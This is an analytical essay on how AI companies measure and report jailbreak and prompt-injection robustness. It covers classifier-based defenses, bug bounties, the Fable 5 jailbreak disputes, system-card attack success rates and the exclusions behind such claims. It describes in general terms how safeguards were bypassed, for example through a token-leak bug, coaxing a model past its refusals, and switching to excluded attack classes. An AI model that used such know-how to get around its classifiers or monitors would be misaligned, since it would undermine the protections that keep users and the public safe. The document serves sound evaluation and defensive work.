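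The argument's main weakness is that all three conditions describe what a novice needs, so a defense that passes the test may still let a skilled attacker get help. By the same arithmetic, a trained chemist who is stuck on one step has a 60% chance of getting past it. Anthropic has since become more worried about skilled attackers. Its launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) names well-resourced attackers as one reason why blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions may no longer be enough.

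Another objection is that an attacker with ten narrow jailbreaks, each good for one question, gets the same ten answers as an attacker with one universal jailbreak. Anthropic can fairly reply that finding ten jailbreaks takes more work than finding one, and that each new attempt gives the company another chance to notice. This makes combined attacks harder, but only if attackers work alone.

### The 2025 bounty

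The defense uses two trained classifiers as filters. One reads the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", Anthropic's term for a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

To test an early version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak report through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues count 183 people as active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs and surveys, they estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract's "over 3,000 hours" is therefore a cautious figure from the low end of that range, although the estimate relies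 on hours that participants reported themselves.

A model graded each answer against a list of the key points that a model without safeguards usually gives for that question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded answer. Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, and nine contained passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained passing answers to more than five.

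The zero at half detail may not mean that there were no universal jailbreaks. The paper defines one as working on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain, but the zero is for reports that answered every question. A report that answered nine out of ten would arguably meet the definition and still not count. The 2026 study sets a lower bar, treating any attack that answers more than five of eight questions as a serious finding. By a similar standard, any of the nine reports that reached eight or nine answers would have counted. The results do support the abstract's more careful claim that nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the questions.

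The nine reports may also look better than they were. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers exploited the scoring and would have been much less useful than an unguarded model's. They acknowledge that the judge could also have scored some answers too low.

To check for combined attacks, the researchers pooled all the reports from each participant. The most successful person had answered six of the ten questions at the stricter level of detail. But the participants were competing for money and had little reason to cooperate, while real attackers can share what they find. Even the hardest question was answered at half detail in four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. Together, the participants had answers to all ten questions at the level that earned a bounty, although no single method had produced them.

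### The report that Anthropic set aside

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a bug in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they attribute the success to the bug and do not count it.

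Leaving the report out is a fair correction if the claim is that the classifiers can recognize harmful answers, because the classifier had flagged the text. The other participants could also have benefited from the bug and still failed, which if anything strengthens the result for the classifiers. But the report should be counted if the claim is that attackers could not get the information out of Anthropic's system, because the participant received text that an attacker could use regardless of which component had failed.

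The abstract's claim is about a "classifier-guarded LLM", which sounds like the whole system. One report in 113 is a small share, but even one success contradicts a claim that nobody succeeded. It would have been clearer to report one universal jailbreak of the system and none of the classifiers, and then to rerun the same attack with the bug fixed. Cunningham and colleagues now list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement because they found that bugs can work as jailbreaks, which makes it harder to treat such a bug as outside the defense.

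Sharma and colleagues also excluded 28 reports as "not being applicable", a large number compared with 113. The exclusions matter if they could not have made the same decision without knowing how well each report had done.

### What the tested system refused

The prototype that withstood the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and refusing so much makes jailbreaks much easier to block. Sharma and colleagues say so plainly in the body of the paper.

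The abstract also gives a much lower figure, a 0.38% increase in refusals, but for a later system with new classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons only. That system faced automated attacks and no bounty. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The abstract's other result, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, comes from the earlier system, so the two results do not describe the same system.

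The paper's two attack success rates also rest on different denominators. For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues first removed every prompt that failed against a model with no safety training, so each remaining prompt was known to work on something. They did not do this when they replayed a random tenth of the queries from the bounty:

| System | Success rate on replayed bounty queries |
|---|---|
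| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first row shows that five in six of these queries failed even against a model that refuses nothing, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. A rate near 100% was therefore never possible, and the 0.5% is best read as a fall from 14%. The replay also gives the classifiers an advantage, as any fixed attack list does.

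### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put an updated version of the defense online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's account, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

This does not contradict the earlier result, in which none of the 183 active participants succeeded. The 3/*n* bound still allows a success rate of about 1.6% among similar people, well above one in 339. The results are also compatible when measured by time spent. If the prototype had been open to one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of seeing none in 4,720 hours would still have been more than one in four. The bounty result was strong evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but not that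 none existed.

The challenge also shows how much the narrow definition can leave out. Four people ended up with all eight answers, but only one method worked on every question. The number of people is closer to what a defender should worry about.

### Findings per thousand queries

Once people have found universal jailbreaks, whether any exist no longer distinguishes a better defense from a worse one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query that attackers sent. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

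They compared four systems. The oldest has separate classifiers for prompts and answers, as in the 2025 paper. The second replaces them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The third adds a first check that takes less compute, so that the exchange classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges. In the fourth, that first check is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity as input.

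| System | Serious findings | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The intervals are a new calculation from the published counts, not Cunningham and colleagues' own. They treat findings as independent events that turn up at a constant rate, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. If the expected number of findings is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

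$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

The 95% interval contains every λ for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For 13 findings it runs from 6.9 to 22.2, and dividing by 695 gives 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries. For two findings it runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which gives 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand.

The two intervals overlap almost completely. That doesn't prove the two rates are equal, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the 921,000 queries sent to these two systems, so if both were equally weak, it would be expected to have 3.7 of the 15 findings. By chance, it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The paper reports 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt (its rounded counts give 2.1), which may be true, but these data can't establish it. The final system had a single finding, but if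 it were no better than the oldest one, a result at least that good would still occur about 15% of the time.

Together, the three newer systems had eight findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. A gap that large in their favor would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The newer designs are probably better as a group if the tests were equally hard, but the paper gives several reasons to doubt that they were.

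### Queries as a measure of effort

Rates per query are comparable across tests only if a query represents about the same amount of effort in each, and often it doesn't. An attacker may spend a day planning one prompt, or let a script send thousands of trivial variations. If someone had sent another 198,000 useless queries to the final system, its rate would have halved without any change in security. This is the same problem as mixing weak attacks with strong ones, except that here the attackers decide the mixture.

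Anthropic also changed the rules between tests. For the two-stage and final systems, participants could send queries without using up credits, which probably encouraged them to send more. The maximum bounty rose to $35,000, but Anthropic paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. This may have discouraged work on attacks that answer six or seven questions, even though those count as serious findings. Participants also received practice questions with their scoring lists, which should have helped them. Anthropic replaced four of the eight test questions, and the systems protected different models. It is hard to say which systems these changes favor overall.

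The denominator is also filtered to include only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the free access for other things. That is sensible, but it makes the denominator depend on the defense being tested. A weak classifier refuses less, so fewer users pass the 5% mark and fewer queries count. An attacker skilled enough to avoid refusals could be excluded altogether.

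Cunningham and colleagues also report discovery times, which are closer to what an attacker would care about. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and each took an average of 27 hours to find by the attackers' own account. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. All five were universal jailbreaks by the standard of the 2025 bounty. On the two-stage system, serious findings took 33 hours on average.

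The paper highlights that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, 30 hours. But that system had only one finding, so its minimum is the time that finding took. The fastest of 13 findings will usually be quicker than a single one, even if both systems are equally hard to break. Total effort is more informative. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at half detail.

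### Attackers outside the bounty

The bounty results also leave out some of the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues write that no single jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. A footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Those findings are not among the five in the table.

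There is a case for leaving the experts' successes out of the rate, because nobody counted their queries in the same way, and adding successes without attempts would distort it. But the main text makes a claim about what any jailbreak could do, and the footnote contradicts it. The footnote is the more important result for someone deciding whether a determined group could break the system. It also affects how to read the final system's clean record, which comes from bounty participants, who had missed what the experts found on the preceding system.

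### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The final system refused 0.05% of queries during a month-long trial on live traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations), for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a share of queries, for a system that covers a wider range of weapons.

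The table offers a better baseline, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design. Its refusal rate was 0.073%, so most of the fall from 0.38% came before the new architecture. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The final system's clear gain was in efficiency, since it needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the old design did. Its refusal rate and bounty results also describe the same system, unlike those in the 2025 paper.

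Refusals rose again with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When a classifier is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August, it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Any test of the original biology safeguards would need repeating after a change of that size.

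### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made the same kind of claim for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, reporting in its launch post that an outside bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or other tool that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards did not exist.

The system card for Fable 5 describes the testing behind that sentence. Anthropic reports that a public contest received about 100,000 attempts, which it believes took on the order of 1,000 hours, but the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The public contest produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Anthropic also lists as caveats that participants could not automate their attacks through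 direct access to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within hours it had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not yet reliably get it to complete long tasks. In the 2025 study, success meant getting answers to questions, and a method that worked on most of them would have counted as universal. For Fable 5, Anthropic's claim about outside testers refers to long tasks that the model carries out itself. That standard is reasonable for hacking, where the danger is the model doing the work, but it is harder for an attacker to meet than the 2025 one.

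Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said he had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public.

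Part of this disagreement is about facts that a third party could check, namely which model wrote an answer and whether the answer is in a textbook. The rest is about the meaning of "jailbreak". If it means getting a model to give help it is meant to refuse, then talking Fable 5 out of its refusals is enough. Under the definition in Anthropic's reply, an attacker must also defeat the classifiers and gain meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Answers about psychological manipulation could then hardly ever count, because the new classifiers don't cover the subject. Franco's 393 successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Anthropic's zero universal ones can both be correct because the two counts use different definitions.

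A second dispute had larger consequences. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This finding would have counted as zero on Anthropic's headline measure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it "narrow" and "non-universal", and objected that such a finding should not be grounds for recalling a model.

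The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That rate covers only a known technique that the classifier was trained to block. The post also says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by that date.

Anthropic's stronger argument was that the finding gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all those it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. It says a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on, while a narrow or unreliable one can get a high rating if it produces something dangerous enough, such as a critical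 new flaw in widely used software. By making breadth one of four criteria, Anthropic concedes much of the objection about skilled attackers. The scale would also make disputes easier to settle, because anyone can give the same request to a weaker model and compare the answers. Anthropic described such a comparison for the Amazon report, but SecurityWeek's account of the Pliny dispute includes only the company's conclusion.

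## What AI companies report and leave out

AI companies usually publish their prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. New cards appear every few weeks. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The model's system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on November 17.

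Google's own researchers reported in a paper that their adaptive attacker reached a 34% success rate within 320 tries against Gemini 4 Argon. Another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, seems to have done better on outside tests. PromptArmor, a security vendor that shares its name with a defense discussed earlier, produced *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on long office tasks. The vendor claims that no other benchmark it knows of has produced a successful attack on Carbon. If the claim is right, the other benchmarks that included Carbon all recorded 0%, partly because of the attacks their developers happened to have.

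Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes its tests in enough detail to check how much each choice affected the results.

### The same model on different surfaces

An agent's test results in a coding tool can be a poor guide to how well it resists attacks on a desktop or in a browser. Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, found no successful attacks, even with 200 tries. On a desktop interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%. In *When Guardrails Fail*, Vachhani (2026) rounds these results and argues that they should change how companies deploy agents. Anthropic's desktop test has 14 scenarios in the Opus 5 card. If the Opus 4.6 test also had 14, attacks succeeded within 200 tries in 11 of them without safeguards and eight with safeguards.

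The 0% for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence even about coding. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also reports results for the later Opus 4.8. The attacker broke 23 of 40 coding scenarios when Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, and 38 of 40 when it did not. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a weaker model, because Anthropic's attacker, a Gray Swan tool called Shade, improves by practicing on earlier models. If that is right, the 0% mostly reflected the limits of the attacker Anthropic had at the time.

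Rankings also change across surfaces. These are the July results for four Claude models, all with extended thinking and without added safeguards. The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries on an external benchmark, and the others give the number of scenarios broken at least once.

| Model | External benchmark | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
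| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 has the worst result on the external benchmark and the best in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5 is close to the best on the external benchmark, but attackers broke it in more than half the browser scenarios. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June, it accurately reported in its summary that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Someone choosing a model for a browser agent on that basis could have picked Mythos 5, which attackers broke in about eight times as many browser scenarios as Sonnet 5.

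### Counting tries or counting scenarios

Anthropic reports its own three tests in two units, the share of tries that worked and the number of scenarios in which at least one try worked. These are the figures for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without safeguards:

| Surface | Tries per scenario | Tries that worked | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% |
| Desktop | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% |
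| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 8.5% |

Coding and desktop use look equally safe, and the browser much worse, when results are counted by attempt, but coding is the worst when they are counted by scenario. The percentages imply about 45 successful coding attacks across 13 scenarios and about 15 successful desktop attacks, all in one scenario. About one in 13 attempts worked in that desktop scenario, so the desktop average understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the target.

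The browser successes were also concentrated. Attackers had ten tries at each scenario, and in the 11 scenarios they broke, about 48 tries worked, or more than four in ten. They would probably have broken more scenarios with 200 tries, so the 8.5% isn't comparable with the 32.5% for coding. Still, the table improves on the Opus 4.5 browser result, whose headline rate of 1.4% counted only tries.

The attackers differed too. Shade worked directly on the desktop scenarios. For coding, it trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then transferred it to Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might well have done better. In the browser, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them.

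Anthropic calls this threat model "deliberately permissive", because a real attacker seldom knows the target's exact setup and risks detection with every try. This reasoning is fair for attacks on a company's private agent but weaker for a product like a browser extension, which an attacker can install and practice on.

The browser test avoids some problems common in older benchmarks. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack and kept them out of training. A program checks whether the injection succeeded.

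### With and without safeguards

The rate without safeguards measures how well the model itself resists injections, whereas the rate with safeguards measures how well a product protects its users. Developers building their own agents on the model need the first rate, as do researchers checking whether training has helped. A product can be safe even if its model often follows injected instructions, as long as the software around the model catches the attacks.

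Anthropic uses probes to inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. It also uses a separate classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Some products offer an "auto mode" that combines the two.

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used extended thinking and in 15 when it did not.

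The zero for Opus 5 is only modest evidence for auto mode, because few attacks succeeded against that model even without safeguards. The results for weaker models are more convincing. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. For Mythos 5, the number fell from 71 to zero. Auto mode evidently stops most of these attacks, whichever model it protects.

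It is less clear whether auto mode would stop attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic describes the browser test as adaptive, but also says the environments were curated and already contained attacks. It doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks after auto mode blocked them. If they didn't, the attacks were adapted to the model but not to the safeguards.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the two layers, the probes and the classifier, separately. If one layer missed 20% of attacks, the other missed 10%, and their errors were independent, only 2% would get past both. But errors in security are often correlated. For example, the probes might miss an instruction that closely resembles the user's own request, and the classifier might then miss the resulting tool call. The published rates cover both layers together, so they can't show how independent the layers' errors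 are.

The most important omission is the default setting of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the browser test ran. Cowork always uses probes, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic left out the probes-only setup because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. The risk for someone who uses Cowork without auto mode probably lies between those two results, but they range from no broken scenarios to 11 or 15, and the card has no measurement in between.

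Anthropic did test probes alone on the other two surfaces. In coding, the probes reduced the number of scenarios the attacker broke from 13 to four for Opus 5 with extended thinking. On the desktop, the attacker broke one scenario with or without probes. Without extended thinking, the share of successful desktop tries rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes on. Anthropic says this was one extra success in 2,800 tries and indistinguishable from noise.

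The two units can also give opposite results on whether probes help. For Mythos 5 in coding, the share of successful tries fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with probes, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. The probes probably didn't make the agent easier to attack, since differences this small could both be due to chance. A company that published only the more favorable unit could therefore report an improvement that the data don't support.

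The injection results also don't include the number of harmless actions the safeguards blocked. An operator deciding whether to turn on auto mode needs that number as much as the reported zero.

### The external benchmark

The 2.0% for Opus 5 comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies. Contestants looked for injections that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. This list of harms seems to exclude text-only attacks. The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, desktop use and other tools. Anthropic and its partners kept 1,130 different contest attacks that transferred well between models.

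Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of tries. For Opus 5, it was 0.2% with one try and 2.0% with 15. The second figure is presumably the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works, averaged over the 28 scenarios. It can't be the share of scenarios in which an attack worked, because one scenario out of 28 would already be 3.6%.

If Anthropic ran each attack once, the 0.2% result may therefore rest on only about two successful attacks out of 1,130. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 (2.0% and 2.6%) could then depend on a single attack. The gap between these two models and other companies' models is much larger. Attacks succeeded within 15 tries 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best of the other companies' models, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one try, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded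 3.1% of the time, more than Opus 5's rate with 15.

The comparison is partly protected against bias in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. It also warns readers not to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. Attacks tend to work best on the model they were developed against, so Gemini's rate would look worse for reasons largely unrelated to its defenses.

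The same reasoning applies to the 2.0%. All 1,130 attacks existed before the test, and nobody revised them in response to Opus 5. Just after presenting these results, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The warning should also cover this benchmark, though Anthropic does not say so. The 2.0% is good evidence that Opus 5 resists attacks that worked on other models. Anthropic's own tests, where the rates per scenario were higher, are the better guide to attackers who adapt.

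### How the companies' results compare

OpenAI's headline results separate direct and indirect prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. The separation is useful because a simple average would be 1.9%, about half the rate that matters for an agent reading strangers' emails. Adding more direct attacks to the test would lower the average further.

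*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores, the percentage of attacks that failed, of 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. The scores are about three points apart, but the corresponding attack success rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. If OpenAI used the same indirect test for both models, indirect attacks succeeded about a quarter less often against GPT-6 Sol than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

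OpenAI and Anthropic both tested the three GPT-5.6 models, and their results rank the models in opposite order. On OpenAI's indirect test, Luna did best (2.94%), then Terra (3.32%), then Sol (3.77%). On the external benchmark that Anthropic ran, Sol did best when attackers had up to 15 tries (20.0%), then Terra (30.4%), then Luna (43.9%). Both rankings can be accurate because the attacks differed and Anthropic's ranking allows repeated tries. But a customer looking for the safest of the three would choose a different model depending on which company's figures they read.

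This also makes general claims of progress hard to use. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be true on the tests OpenAI ran, but the improvement could be much larger or smaller on another surface or with more attack attempts.

Google puts more weight on attackers who adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper on the work of Google DeepMind's security team, describes adaptive attacks that the team runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends combining a hardened model with checks on its inputs and outputs and with limits in the surrounding system. The later 34% figure for Gemini 4 Argon applies to the model without outside defenses, so it doesn't measure how well that combination works. The attackers in that test also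 had an easier goal than in Gray Swan's benchmark, since any unrelated action counted as a success and most of the actions were harmless.

The table lists the main tests behind these comparisons. The rates for Meta's model and the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic, a competitor.

| Company and model | Surfaces | Tries | Safeguards | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | Coding, desktop | 200 | Off; probes on | Tries and scenarios |
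| Anthropic: Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | Off; auto mode on | Tries and scenarios |
| Anthropic: Opus 5, external benchmark | Coding, desktop, other tools | Up to 15 | Off | Chance of success, averaged |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | Coding, desktop, other tools | Up to 15 | Any in the public service | Chance of success, averaged |
| Meta: Muse Spark, same benchmark | Coding, desktop, other tools | Up to 15 | Any in the public service | Chance of success, averaged |
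| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Agents using tools | Up to 320 | Off | Scenarios |

### Tests that disappear between versions

In 2026 Anthropic stopped using a prominent injection test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which was the source of the Opus 4.5 result of 63.0% within 100 tries. Anthropic said in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish one model from the next.

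Anthropic had a good reason to replace the old benchmark, and its models still fail on the new one. But the old benchmark ran to 100 tries and the new one stops at 15, so comparing 63.0% on the old one with 2.0% on the new one would be meaningless. Anthropic partly makes up for this by also running Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on the new benchmark. Running Opus 4.5 on it too would have connected the old results to the new ones.

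The Opus 5 card also has no results yet from a live bug bounty, in which people attack the latest model directly. Earlier cards included these results, and Anthropic writes in a footnote that the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up and promises to add the results. Of the tests, a bounty is the most likely to find what automated attackers miss. In the study of 12 defenses described earlier, people did better than the automated attacker.

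OpenAI has moved in the other direction at least once, adding the injection results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, ten days after Anthropic published its own rates for the same models. It has also kept reporting direct attacks, with figures for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI gives prompt injection its own heading in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, and in two October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

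The September card lists "Static Jailbreak Evaluations" and a section on jailbreaks over several turns, but the October card for Sol and Luna lists only the second. OpenAI may have dropped the fixed jailbreak set, or it may only have moved the results under the general heading for jailbreaks. Readers could tell which if each card included a short list of tests added, retired and renamed since the previous one, which would take little effort to write.

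### The price of publishing the counts

Most of these criticisms of Anthropic are possible only because it published its counts. It could have reported that 0.56% of coding attacks worked and left out the 13 broken scenarios. It could also have reported the browser test only with auto mode on, where none of the four Claude models had a rate above 0.08%. Researchers at Google DeepMind also risked criticism by publishing a 34% rate for their own company's model.

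If one company reports that attackers broke 13 of 40 scenarios and a rival reports 0% without explanation, a buyer will probably prefer the rival, and companies know this. But the 0% is no reason to prefer the rival's product unless the rival also discloses how many tries the attacker had, whether the safeguards were on, and what the percentage counts.

Anthropic published the counts, but it is not a neutral party. It ran the comparison in which its own model came first, and it decided when to retire the old benchmark. Government institutes and competing companies helped build the new one, so it is less likely to have been designed to favor Claude. More of the doubt would be removed if an outside tester ran every company's model with the same number of tries, both with and without safeguards.

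## When an exclusion is legitimate

No defense stops every attack, so developers have to exclude some attacks to claim anything. A precise scope also lets them claim more. CaMeL's designers can make guarantees about an agent's tool calls partly because they exclude what the agent tells its user. Researchers could compare image classifiers because they agreed on the same limit on pixel changes. In a large system, exclusions also divide the work. The team that filters prompts doesn't have to prevent server theft, as long as someone else does.

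Some exclusions are hardly controversial. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its safeguards against weapons misuse aren't meant to stop someone from learning a single, widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

One argument against exclusions is that attackers can read them too. An attacker who learns that a filter ignores images will send an image. Another is that most readers remember only the headline result. The FIDES paper disclosed its exclusions, but a vendor's blog post repeated only the claim that FIDES had stopped every attack. Developers also have an incentive to exclude too much, because every weak spot they leave out improves their reported results.

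### Six tests

An exclusion is easier to justify if the testers set it before they saw the results, because afterwards they can rule out whatever succeeded. But some faults only show up in the results, such as AgentDojo counting a blocked invitation as a successful attack. A late exclusion can be acceptable if the testers apply the same rule to every case and report the count with and without it.

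Setting an exclusion early isn't enough to make it legitimate, because developers usually know their product's weak spots before they test it. A team whose filter can't read images can exclude images on the first day. The reason for an exclusion should therefore concern attackers or harm. For example, attackers may have no way to send images to the product, or nothing to gain by it. It is also fair to test a tool only for its intended purpose, if its developers describe it as narrowly as they tested it. "Our filter doesn't handle images" is a good product description, but it gives users no reason to think they are protected from image attacks.

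It also matters whether anyone measured the excluded attacks. Without a success rate, readers can't tell how much risk those attacks pose, and even a small test can reveal a serious weakness. Some kinds of attack are hard to measure, though. A company can't hire a foreign intelligence service to attack it, and publishing the prompts that produce weapons advice would help people who want to misuse them. In such cases, the developers can at least say that they have no measurement.

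Many people will read only the title, the abstract or the press release, so the main exclusion belongs there. A headline has no room for every assumption behind a security claim, but it can include the one an attacker is most likely to exploit. For example, "stops injections that trigger forbidden tool calls" is only a few words longer than "stops injections".

An exclusion does less damage when another safeguard protects against the excluded attacks, such as a second filter, a person who approves payments, or a bank that can reverse them. But the model's developer may leave those attacks to the application's developer, who may leave them to a user who doesn't know about them. A developer who relies on another safeguard should name it and say who has tested it against the excluded attacks.

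The last test is how cheaply an attacker can switch to the excluded class. Suppose attacks succeed at rate *a* on the included class and *b* on the excluded one, a success is worth *V* to the attacker, and switching costs *c*. Switching pays if

$$(b-a)\,V > c$$

If included attacks never work, excluded ones work 75% of the time, and a success is worth $1,000 (*V*), the attacker gains by switching whenever the cost of switching (*c*) is below $750. Testers can only guess at *V* and *c*, and *c* can fall sharply when somebody publishes a tool. Even a rough guess is useful because costs vary so much, from almost nothing for rewording a planted sentence to possibly a great deal for recruiting an employee of the target company.

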